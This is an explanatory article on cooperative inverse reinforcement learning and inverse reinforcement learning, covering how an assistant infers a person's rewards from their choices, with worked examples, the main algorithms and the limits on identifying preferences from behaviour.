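# Inferring human reward from behaviour in other situations: indirect evidence in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

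## What it means to learn a reward from someone's actions

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing in advance what the person values. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). It is a game with two players, the person and a learning machine called the agent. Both score by the same rule, but only the person knows it, so the agent has to work it out, mainly by watching what the person does. The model comes from research on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people actually have. It builds on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the older and simpler problem of inferring someone's goals from their behaviour.

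Suppose a household agent finds a full pot of coffee on a heating plate that is still on. If nobody does anything, the coffee will probably scorch. Nobody has told the agent how bad that would be, and it has never watched the person deal with a scorched pot, because the person switches the plate off every morning before leaving the room. But someone who takes the trouble to prevent a situation every day probably dislikes it, so the agent can use this habit to judge how bad a scorched pot would be without letting the coffee scorch. The habit is indirect evidence, which is information about how good a situation is that the agent gets without being in the situation and receiving its reward.

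### States, actions and what an action is worth

Researchers usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) presents the Markov decision process as the common framework of IRL and a neighbouring branch of economics.

A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, as the model represents it. The kitchen example has four states: a fresh pot on a hotplate that is switched on and, an hour later, hot, lukewarm or scorched coffee. An *action* is something the person can do in a state, such as switching the plate off or leaving it on. The *transition function*, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. Suppose switching the plate off always leads to lukewarm coffee, while leaving it on leads to scorched coffee with probability 0.8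 and hot coffee with probability 0.2. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state (or each state and action) according to how good it is for the person, by the person's own judgment. Here, hot coffee gets 10, lukewarm 6 and scorched 0. A *policy* specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action.

Rewards that come later usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times its face value. The value of an action is then whatever it earns now plus the discounted average of what it leads to:

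Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states, and V(s′) is the most reward one can expect to collect from s′ onwards. If γ = 0.9, the present moment carries no reward, and the episode ends after the hour, then switching off is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and leaving the plate on is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10) = 1.8, so this person switches it off.

Suppose a second person does not mind burnt coffee and would score the scorched pot at 6. For them, leaving the plate on is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10) = 6.12, which is more than 5.4, so they walk out without touching it. The two people differ only in how they value a scorched pot, but that difference changes what they do with a fresh one. All inference from indirect evidence depends on this link between how someone values one situation and how they act in another.

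An observer who does not know which of the two people is in the kitchen can start with a probability for each and revise it by Bayes' rule, multiplying each probability by how likely that hypothesis made the observed action and then rescaling so that the results add up to one. Suppose the observer starts at 50% for each, and expects a person who hates scorched coffee to switch the plate off on 90% of mornings and a person who does not mind to do so on 30%. Seeing the plate switched off once gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the first hypothesis and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the second, which rescale to 75% and 25%. Seeing it a second time raises the first to 90%. The probabilities before an observation are the *prior*, and those after it the *posterior*. The expected rates of 90% and 30% come from an assumption about how people turn preferences into actions, called a *human model*, rather than from the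 data. Many later errors can come from this assumption.

### Trial and error, and the alternative to it

Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) needs no theory of the person. The agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action. After each step it moves the relevant estimate towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Rawat and Rust note that these estimates are certain to converge only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. In chess, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, an agent can play many games against itself without doing any harm, but in the kitchen the same trial and error would waste a lot of coffee.

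Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, call each state in ordinary RL "self-observing", meaning that the agent learns the reward of a state only when it is in that state. An agent with a neural network will still guess the rewards of states it has never visited, based on their resemblance to states it has visited, but it learns to make those guesses only from rewards it has received itself.

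Someone also has to supply the reward values, which is easy for chess. But RL gives no guidance on what reward function would train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg, an example Rawat and Rust repeat from earlier work on learning from human feedback.

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines IRL as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The agent receives no rewards and instead looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour it observes. Usually several would, and Ng and Russell already treated this as the central difficulty. An inferred reward function is still more useful than a recording of the behaviour, because it can rank options that nobody in the data faced. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward function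 with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. It captures how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and using it to recommend routes improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

### Why the agent should not want coffee

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in the plan of having a helpful machine watch a person, learn their reward function through IRL, and act on it. They illustrate the simpler flaw with coffee. People's behaviour, especially in the morning, conveys a desire for coffee, and an agent running IRL will learn this. If it then adopts the reward function as its own, it will get coffee for itself. It should instead learn that it is good for *the person* to have coffee, and bring them some.

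CIRL gives the agent the fixed objective of maximising the person's reward. Watching the person changes only what the agent believes that reward to be, so the agent gets better at pursuing the same objective as evidence comes in.

The other flaw is that IRL assumes the person acts efficiently, as though no agent were there. A person who knows that a machine is learning from them may instead teach it, for example by taking a slower route through the task to show where the spare coffee is. CIRL allows for such teaching, which changes how the agent should interpret an action and needs separate treatment.

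### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as a tuple, a fixed list of ingredients:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

- S is the set of world states.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the person and to the agent (the letters stand for "human" and "robot").
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability of the next state, given the current one and both players' actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, describes what this particular person values. It stays the same throughout the game, and only the person sees it.
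- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward, a single number that both players score.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the probability distribution over starting states and reward parameters.
- γ is the discount factor.

At the start of the game, the starting state and θ are drawn from P₀. Only the person observes θ, but both players know the distribution it came from, which serves as the agent's prior. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions. Both then receive the reward R and see each other's action, and the state changes according to T. In the kitchen example, θ could simply be the value of a scorched pot, either 0 or 6.

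The agent does not observe the reward, even though the definition says both players "receive" it at every step. The reward measures how well the agent performs, but the agent's policy takes only past states and actions as input, so the agent cannot work backwards from its score to θ. Everything it learns about θ beyond the prior comes from what the person does.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the agent's belief about θ (its current posterior), so the agent doesn't need to remember the rest of the history. They prove this by turning the two-player game into a decision problem for a single player who cannot see part of the state. This problem has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, so four kitchen states and two candidate values of θ make eight. For realistic problems, the reduced version is still very hard to solve, though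 it is exponentially easier than the general problem of two cooperating players who each have private information.

Later authors mostly call the same thing an *assistance game*, and often let the players take turns. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the person moves first in each step. The agent sees the move, updates its belief by Bayes' rule, and then chooses its own action. This order suits the kitchen example better than simultaneous moves, since a helper would normally look before acting.

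### Three meanings of "unobserved"

The scorched pot counts as unobserved for more than one reason, and the reasons call for different remedies.

An agent may never have observed the reward of a given state. In ordinary RL, it can then only extrapolate. In a CIRL game as defined above, the agent normally doesn't observe the reward of any state. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that helps a person choose among slot-machine arms with unknown payoffs. The agent sees which arms the person pulls but never what a pull pays. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) is less strict. In its repeated game, the agent sees the reward of each round it plays, though not what other actions would have earned. When the agent can't observe rewards, the basic remedy is to use the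 person's choices as evidence about the states they lead to, as the next section explains. Later sections cover other sources of evidence, such as instructions and text, and how to keep all of this evidence reliable.

The agent may never have seen the person act in a particular state, even if it knows that state's reward. For example, someone might have told it that scorched coffee is worth zero, though it has never seen the person face a scorched pot. A copied policy has no entry for the new state, but a reward function can have one. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a learned reward function probably just needs extending to new states, whereas a learned policy might have to be thrown away. The navigation experiment in the CIRL paper relies on such an extension. The agent watches one path across a grid and then starts again from a random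 cell. It can score cells the path never touched because the reward is a weighted sum of features that every cell has to some degree, so the agent only needs to learn the weights. But the path may not determine the weights, and "just needs extending" is optimistic when several reward functions fit the same behaviour and disagree about the new state. The section on which rewards behaviour can determine discusses this problem.

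The person or the agent may be unable to see part of the current state. Suppose the person leaves the plate on and goes out by a door from which they can't see its indicator light. An agent that can see the light, and assumes the person can too, will conclude that burnt coffee does not bother them. The original definition of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning excludes such cases because both players observe the whole state. (The agent never sees θ, but θ describes the person, not the kitchen.) Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) note in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that earlier analyses kept this assumption. They drop it, giving each player a set of possible observations and adding a rule for how likely each observation is. A later section, after the one on choosing a human model, covers what the person knows and sees.

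### Where the idea came from

According to Arora and Doshi, Russell introduced IRL in a three-page extended abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), and suggested using it to build computational models of human and animal behaviour. Two years later, Ng and Russell described the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal and gave three algorithms for choosing among them. Fern and colleagues (2014) came close to CIRL with hidden-goal decision processes, in which an assistant helps someone whose goal it cannot see, but they modelled the person as part of the environment. In CIRL, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the person as a player with their own reasons to inform the agent.

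Lawrence Chan, first author of the bandit paper, writes in *Post-mortem-ing My Earliest ML Research Paper, 7 Years Later* that games of this kind "never really saw much traction". By 2022 the standard approach was a cruder one, in which researchers trained a reward model on human preferences and optimised a neural network against it, with no person acting alongside. Chan thinks the formalism was too hard to apply to large models and, as theory, not very fruitful. The claim that it was too hard to apply now looks less certain. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to help build houses in a Minecraft-like world with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, where earlier work had managed fewer than twenty. The agent reduced the number of actions that human players needed. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have since given the first provably efficient learning algorithms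 for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, these earn on average at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

The observation most relevant to the scorched pot comes from Everitt and colleagues, who were studying what happens when an agent's reward signal is wrong in some states. They noticed that in CIRL, as in learning values from stories or having a person carefully evaluate a situation from time to time, the agent can learn about the value of a state other than the one it is in. They called this property decoupled feedback and used it to detect false reward signals. They added that when a person acts in CIRL, the agent learns less about the state the person is in than about how the states they could reach from it compare with one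 another.

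## Turning one action into evidence about other states

A person standing in a hallway can go left into the kitchen or right into the workshop, and goes left. An agent watching gets some evidence about the reward of being in the workshop, even though the person didn't go in. It gets almost no evidence about the reward of being in the hallway, where the person made the choice.

### Why the current state drops out

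If rewards attach to states, the two doors are worth:

Q(hallway, left) = R(hallway) + γ V(kitchen)

Q(hallway, right) = R(hallway) + γ V(workshop)

R(hallway) appears in both lines, so it cannot make one door better than the other. Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses this cancellation to prove Ng and Russell's condition for optimal behaviour. The condition is that, in every state, the action the person takes must lead to next states worth at least as much, on average, as the next states of any other action.

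There are two exceptions. A reward for the action itself, such as the effort of pushing a heavy door, does not cancel. The current state's reward also does not cancel if the person could have stayed there. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone who moves from A to B may like B or may dislike A. Disliking A explains the move only if the person could have stayed in A or come back to it, which would make A one of the states that can follow.

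The condition still contains V, which depends on the unknown rewards. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write out the step that removes it. Let r be the list of rewards, one per state. Let P* be the table of transition probabilities when the person takes their usual action in each state, and Pₐ the same table for some other action a. The values v of following the person's policy satisfy v = r + γP*v, which rearranges to v = (I − γP*)⁻¹ r, where I is the identity matrix. The person's policy is optimal exactly when P*v is at least as large as Pₐv in every state, so:

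(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0, for every other action a

The inverse matrix equals I + γP* + γ²P*² + …, and its entries are the expected number of times the person will be in each state from now on, with later visits discounted. Each row of the inequality is a linear constraint on r, the only unknown.

In the coffee example, suppose the agent already knows that lukewarm coffee is worth 6 and hot coffee 10, and let x be the reward for a scorched pot. Switching the plate off is optimal only if 6 ≥ 0.8x + 0.2 × 10, so x is at most 5. This gives the agent an upper limit on x even though no one has scorched a pot. It has no lower limit, since a person who values a scorched pot at −1,000 would also switch the plate off.

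A reward function that gives every state the same number satisfies all these constraints, so an algorithm needs another rule to choose between reward functions. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes favouring rewards under which the person's actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, with a penalty that pushes most rewards towards zero. Zhu and colleagues applied this rule to a 16 × 16 grid, giving the algorithm the optimal action in every cell. It recovered rewards in 1.65 seconds, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true ones (1 means perfectly aligned, and random rewards score about 0). The policy derived from these rewards matched the optimal action in 94% of cells.

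### From an inequality to a probability

The inequality assumes that the person never makes a mistake. Suppose they go left on nine mornings and right on the tenth. Going left requires V(kitchen) ≥ V(workshop) and going right requires the reverse, so the two rooms must be worth exactly the same, which is a strange conclusion when the person went left nine times out of ten.

The usual repair is a human model in which better actions are more likely but not certain:

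P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum runs over all actions b open to the person. This model is called Boltzmann rationality. The person chooses at random when β = 0 and picks the best action more often as β grows. The current state's reward cancels here too, because it contributes the same factor to the numerator and to every term of the denominator. The next section discusses whether people really choose like this.

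Bayes' rule then turns the action into evidence:

P(R | s, a) ∝ P(a | s, R) × P(R)

In the hallway example, there are three equally likely hypotheses about the rewards of the kitchen and the workshop: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The episode ends at the door and γ is 1, which simplifies the arithmetic. With β = 2, a person with rewards (1, 0) goes left with probability e² / (e² + 1) = 0.881. The probability is 0.119 for a person with rewards (0, 1) and 0.5 for an indifferent person. Each prior is 1/3, so the posteriors after the person goes left are these three probabilities divided by their sum, 1.5.

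| Rewards (kitchen, workshop) | Prior | Posterior, β = 0 | Posterior, β = 2 | Posterior, β without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.587 | 0.667 |
| (0, 1) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.079 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Expected reward of the workshop | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.246 | 0.167 |

At β = 2, the workshop's expected reward is 0.079 × 1 + 0.333 × 0.5, or about 0.246, down from 0.5. The kitchen's rises to 0.754. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to go either way under every hypothesis, so both expected rewards stay at 0.5. As β grows without limit, the three probabilities of going left approach 1, 0 and 0.5, since an indifferent person still chooses at random, and the workshop's expected reward falls to 1/6. It can't fall further after one choice, because even a perfectly reliable person might have been indifferent.

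The model can now account for the person who chose left nine times and right once. At β = 2, the posterior probability of (1, 0) is about 0.975, and the model treats the choice of right on the tenth morning as a slip.

Some of the workshop's fall comes from the list of hypotheses, in which the two rewards always add up to 1, so a better kitchen means a worse workshop. Suppose instead that each room is independently worth 0 or 1, with equal odds. Seeing the person go left then lowers the workshop from 0.5 to 0.31 and raises the kitchen to 0.69. The workshop still falls, because the action is a comparison between the two rooms. But the hypotheses "both rooms are worth 0" and "both are worth 1" keep exactly the probability they had, 1/4 each. The agent has learned about the difference between the rooms and nothing about their overall level. (More hallway mornings would not help, as the section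 on which rewards behaviour can determine explains.)

In a CIRL game, the agent updates its belief about θ this way if the person is not trying to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the two best-known forms of IRL, Bayesian and maximum-entropy, as ways of estimating θ for such a person, whom they call "noisily expert".

### How far the evidence reaches

For a fixed policy afterwards, the difference between two actions is a weighted sum over all states x:

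Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = Σ_x [Nₐ(x) − N_b(x)] R(x)

Nₐ(x) is the expected discounted number of visits to x after the person takes action a, and N_b(x) is the same for b. The larger the gap between the two counts, the more the choice between a and b depends on R(x), and the more evidence it gives about R(x). If the gap is the same size, the choice gives as much evidence about a state the person avoided as about one they entered.

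If neither action can lead to x, both counts are zero and the choice gives no direct evidence about x. The same is true if both actions lead to x equally. For example, if two doors of a building open onto the same street, a person's choice of door reveals nothing about how much they value the street.

Because of the discount factor, an action is weaker evidence about more distant states. If the kitchen and the workshop are ten steps further away, with γ = 0.9 and no rewards along the way, their rewards are multiplied by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, when the person chooses a door. Seeing the person go left then lowers the workshop's expected reward only to 0.388, compared with 0.246 when the rooms are next to the hallway.

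Lack of control has a similar effect. Suppose the doors are unreliable, so that the left one leads to the kitchen 60% of the time and to the workshop otherwise, and the right one does the reverse. With γ back at 1, the workshop's expected reward falls only to 0.434. If both doors led to each room half the time, the person's choice would provide no evidence, because the two rows of transition probabilities in the matrix form would be identical and their difference would be zero.

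An action is also weaker evidence about a bad state if the person could easily avoid that state later. V is the value of the best continuation, so it wouldn't include the harm from that state. Suppose the owner of the coffee pot could come back after half an hour and switch the plate off then. Leaving it on now would no longer mean a scorched pot, even for someone who hates scorched coffee, so switching it off now would reveal much less about how bad scorching is. Evidence about a state nobody enters is strongest when the person gives something up to avoid it and would have no later chance to avoid it.

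An action also provides no evidence if all the agent's hypotheses predict it equally well. If every hypothesis makes the kitchen worth exactly 1 more than the workshop, seeing the person go left doesn't change the agent's beliefs.

A single efficient route is therefore fairly uninformative. In the navigation experiment from the CIRL paper, an agent that watched an expert path located the point of highest reward but learned little else about the grid.

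### Reaching other states through shared features

Suppose there is also a garage, and no door in the hallway leads to it. The weighted sum gives the garage no weight, so if the agent keeps an independent estimate for every state, its estimate for the garage will never change. That estimate can change if the agent instead assumes that different states have something in common.

The standard assumption is the one from the CIRL navigation experiment, that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

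R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

Each φ is a feature of the state, and the weights w are the same in every state. Suppose heating is the only relevant feature of the kitchen, and the garage has the same heating and no other relevant feature. The garage then has the same reward as the kitchen under every hypothesis, so one step through the left door raises the garage's expected reward from 0.5 to 0.754. A shed's expected reward stays at 0.5 if its only feature has a separate weight and the agent's beliefs about the two weights are independent.

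The garage probably also contains tools. If the designer had listed "contains tools" as the relevant feature instead of heating, the garage would resemble the workshop, and the same step through the same door would lower the garage's expected reward to 0.246. The designer's choice of features determines whether that step raises or lowers the garage's expected reward, and nothing the person did in the hallway can show which choice was right.

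In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) restate Ng and Russell's condition in terms of features. If μₐ is the list of discounted feature totals the person can expect after action a, then choosing a over b implies w · (μₐ − μ_b) ≥ 0, where w is the list of reward weights. This inequality cuts the space of possible weights in half, and each further observation either narrows the remaining space or leaves it unchanged. Their example is a grid of six white or grey cells with the exit in the top left corner. One efficient path shows that neither colour has a positive weight and that grey is no better than white, but the two colours could still be equally bad. A path from the top right corner, where the person has to take a detour to avoid grey, narrows the weights as far as knowing the person's entire policy would.

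Roads suit this approach because a few properties describe many of them. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) learned how taxi drivers weigh road type, speed limit and number of lanes, rather than how much they like particular streets. The model can therefore predict routes in places a driver has never been. They also asked 21 students to choose among routes between familiar places under six conditions, such as rush hour or fresh snow. Fifteen changed their route with the conditions. A model with no feature for weather or time of day would have to treat those changes as noise or attribute them to one of the features it does have.

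Shehab and colleagues try to avoid naming the features in advance. They look for the smallest set of features that could explain the whole sequence of behaviour of a person whose rewards change over time. This still assumes that few features matter, but that is a weaker assumption than specifying which ones do.

### Bayesian IRL

The hallway calculation lists every hypothesis and updates each one. When every state has its own reward, there are far too many combinations to list. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) keeps the same update but replaces the list with random sampling.

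The designer first chooses a prior over rewards. If nothing is known, it can be uniform between a lowest and a highest reward. If most states probably don't matter, a prior concentrated around zero is better. The prior can also link the rewards of different states, which partly replaces features. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior in which similar situations tend to have similar rewards, since, for example, it hardly matters whether a door is locked once the player has the treasure.

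The likelihood is the Boltzmann formula, multiplied over all observed actions. A sampler called PolicyWalk then explores the possible reward functions:

1. Start from a random reward function and compute the optimal policy for it.
2. Propose a small change to the reward function.
3. Check whether the old policy is still optimal under the changed rewards. If not, repair it, which usually takes only a few steps.
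4. Compare the posterior probabilities of the two reward functions. Move to the new one if it is more probable. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
5. Repeat from step 2, and average the reward functions visited.

The average of the samples estimates the posterior mean, which was 0.246 for the workshop. Their spread indicates how uncertain each state's reward still is, which a single best-fitting reward function would not show.

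The comparison in step 4 has to include the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, because it differs between reward functions. Without it, going left would fit the hypothesis that the person values both rooms at 1 just as well as the hypothesis that they value only the kitchen, although someone who values both rooms at 1 goes left only half the time. Ramachandran and Amir's proof that the sampler converges quickly treats this denominator as constant, so the proof does not quite cover the model in the hallway example.

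They tested the method on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using simulated experts that either had not finished learning or looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Bayesian IRL came substantially closer than Ng and Russell's algorithm to both the true rewards and the best achievable behaviour. They also showed that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of their model, returning the single most probable reward function when the agent knows the person's entire optimal policy and the prior favours rewards near zero.

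### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from whole paths instead of single actions. Suppose a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A good model of the driver should predict the same totals for the same trips. Many models would, including an absurd one that avoids interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and on that trip drives in circles for 136 miles. Ziebart and colleagues choose the model with the greatest entropy, which means the one that spreads probability over paths as evenly as the totals allow. That model always has the form:

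P(path) ∝ exp(w · f)

Here f is the list of feature totals along the path and w is the list of weights, so w · f is the path's total reward. The formula is exact when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour.

To find the weights, the algorithm starts from a guess and works backwards from the ends of the paths, adding up exp(reward) over every way of continuing from each state. These sums give the probability of each action. It then works forwards from the starting state to calculate the expected number of visits to each state, and from those the predicted feature totals. If the drivers used more interstate than predicted, the weight on interstates goes up, and if they used less, it goes down. The procedure stops when the predicted totals match the drivers' totals.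 When each action has a certain outcome, any local optimum is also a global one, so small steps that improve the fit lead to the best fit.

The maximum-entropy model differs from Ramachandran and Amir's action-by-action model when routes branch. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. One leaves A by its own road, while the other two share a road at first and split later. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of 1/3. The action-by-action model gives each of the two roads out of A a probability of 1/2, because they are equally good, so the separate route gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. If drivers used all three routes equally, an agent with the action-by-action model would see the first route less often than it expected and conclude that drivers somewhat disliked it.

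Ziebart and colleagues compared the two on GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 feature totals, trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the other 7,403.

| Model | Share of route distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
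| Action-by-action (Boltzmann) | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Most of the improvement over assuming that drivers take the fastest route comes from learning their preferences at all. Choosing the better of the two probability models adds a smaller but statistically significant improvement.

A later version, maximum *causal* entropy, handles random outcomes correctly by letting each action depend only on what has happened so far. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

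### Avoiding repeated planning

Every time the reward function changes, both procedures have to solve a planning problem again to work out how a person with those rewards would behave. Rawat and Rust estimate that one round of the simplest planning method takes about |A| × |S|² operations, which is ten million for ten actions and a thousand states. A single solution can take many rounds.

Computing rewards from values is much easier than computing values from rewards, which requires planning. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this to speed up the Bayesian method. Its sampler proposes values and computes the rewards that would produce them, and it scales better than PolicyWalk.

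*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) goes further and drops the search over reward functions. Its method, GenPQR, uses a soft form of the Boltzmann model in which the person's later choices are noisy too, and it attaches rewards to pairs of states and actions. In its simplest form it needs one reference action, such as doing nothing, whose reward the designer already knows. It then works as follows:

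1. Train a classifier to predict the person's action in each state, and take the logarithm of each predicted probability.
2. Estimate a Q-function by ordinary regression. The target for each observed step is the log-probability of the action, minus the known reward of the reference action, plus the discounted current estimate for taking the reference action in the next state. Refit until the estimates settle.
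3. The reward of an action is its Q-value minus the Q-value of the reference action in the same state, plus the reference action's known reward.

In the hallway, nothing follows the door, so the regression adds nothing. Suppose the person goes left on 88.1% of mornings, and the designer fixes the reward for going right at 0. The log-probabilities of going left and right are −0.127 and −2.127, so the inferred reward for going left is their difference, 2. That could mean a reward difference of 1 with β = 2, or of 2 with β = 1, because choices alone give only the product of β and the reward.

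In simulations with 200 observed trajectories and a rarely used reference action, GenPQR estimated the rewards with a mean squared error of 0.91, compared with 2.60 for DeepPQR, the earlier method it generalises. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common reference action, the errors were closer, at 0.60 and 0.70. GenPQR has a larger advantage when there are many actions, because its regression uses data from all of them, while DeepPQR's uses only the steps on which the person took the reference action.

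The logarithm is the weak point because it falls without limit as a predicted probability approaches zero, so in practice the designer sets a minimum probability. The owner of the coffee pot switches the plate off every morning, so the data contain no case of leaving it on. Lowering the minimum from 1% to 0.1% would increase GenPQR's penalty for leaving it on by about 2.3, even though the data are the same.

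## Choosing a model of how the person decides

Suppose the person in the hallway goes left every morning purely out of habit, and might well enjoy the workshop more. An agent that uses the Boltzmann model with β = 2 and the same three hypotheses as before is 59% sure after one morning that the kitchen is worth 1 and the workshop 0. After five mornings it is 94% sure, and its estimate of the workshop's reward has fallen from an initial 0.5 to 0.03. But these choices give no evidence about the reward of either room, because the person would have gone left whatever was behind the doors.

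*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that when a person doesn't decide in the way the human model assumes, the inferred reward is still well defined but need not be the person's. The agent can't detect this from the calculation. Rohin Shah, who has studied whether agents can learn people's biases, explains on the podcast AXRP why repeated mistakes cause this problem for a Boltzmann model. The model treats each mistake as independent bad luck, so if someone makes the same mistake every time, it is far more likely under the model that they wanted the result.

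### The main options

The previous section modelled the person as either exactly optimal, which rules out mistakes, or Boltzmann-rational, which allows random ones. In the maximum causal entropy model, the person gives up some reward to keep their choices as varied as possible. One justification, from *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is that people with limited ability to plan probably avoid strategies that a small mistake would ruin.

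None of these models has room for mistakes that always go in the same direction, and people make many of those. A designer who knows of a particular bias can build it into the model. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, do this by changing one part at a time of the calculation that gives each state its value:

| Part of the calculation | Change | Person it describes |
|---|---|---|
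| Picking the best action | Better actions become more likely instead of certain | Makes random slips (Boltzmann) |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Likely outcomes seem even likelier | Overestimates their control over events |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Good (or bad) outcomes seem likelier | Optimist (or pessimist) |
| Size of rewards | Large amounts shrink, and losses count more than gains | Fears losses |
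| Adding up rewards | The largest reward counts instead of the total | Judges an experience by its peak |
| Discounting | Later rewards count for much less, or for nothing after a few steps | Short-sighted |
| Discounting | Steep at first, then shallow | Impatient now, patient about the distant future |

The agent can also learn the human model from data, or assume that the person is still finding out what they like and will choose better later. (People also act on false beliefs about the situation they are in, which is the subject of the next section.)

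### Why watching for longer cannot settle it

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour is enough to determine which human model is right.

A human model p takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The pair (p, R) fits a person whose policy is π if p(R) = π. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the agent already knows π perfectly, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. Even then, the human model that returns π for every reward function fits when paired with any R. So behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

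That human model is silly, but it isn't the only odd one that fits. Let R_π be the reward function that gives 1 for whichever action the person takes in each state and 0 for every other action. Then all of these pairs reproduce the person's policy exactly:

- a rational person with reward R_π, who always takes the action with the highest immediate reward;
- an anti-rational person with reward −R_π, who always takes the action with the lowest;
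- an indifferent person with a reward of zero everywhere, who follows π regardless.

A person who goes left in the hallway might like going left, might hate it and always do what they hate, or might not care and go left anyway. The true explanation also has a counterpart in which both the reward and the way the person acts on it are reversed. If the person has human model p and reward R, someone who has reward −R and pursues the opposite of their reward would behave identically, so the agent can't distinguish what the person wants from its exact opposite.

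Researchers can resolve some other ambiguities in IRL by watching an optimal person in many different environments. That wouldn't resolve this one, because the anti-rational person with the reversed reward would act the same way as the rational one in every environment.

The usual way out of such problems is to prefer the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, and they argue that this doesn't select the right pair either:

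1. Any pair that fits already contains the policy, because running p on R produces π. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn π into any of the odd pairs above. Those pairs are therefore about as simple as a pair that fits can be.
3. Reversing both halves of the true pair also takes only a few lines, so the true reward and its opposite are about equally simple.
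4. The true pair contains information that π does not, namely which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A true account of the person would have to state how large each effect is.

So a preference for simplicity favours the odd pairs. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the true pair needs this extra information, and they support the claim with examples. In one, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, which suggests that judging someone's rationality involves choices that the behaviour doesn't determine. The rest of the argument depends somewhat on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true pair had the shortest program, but in any ordinary language the extra lines are few.

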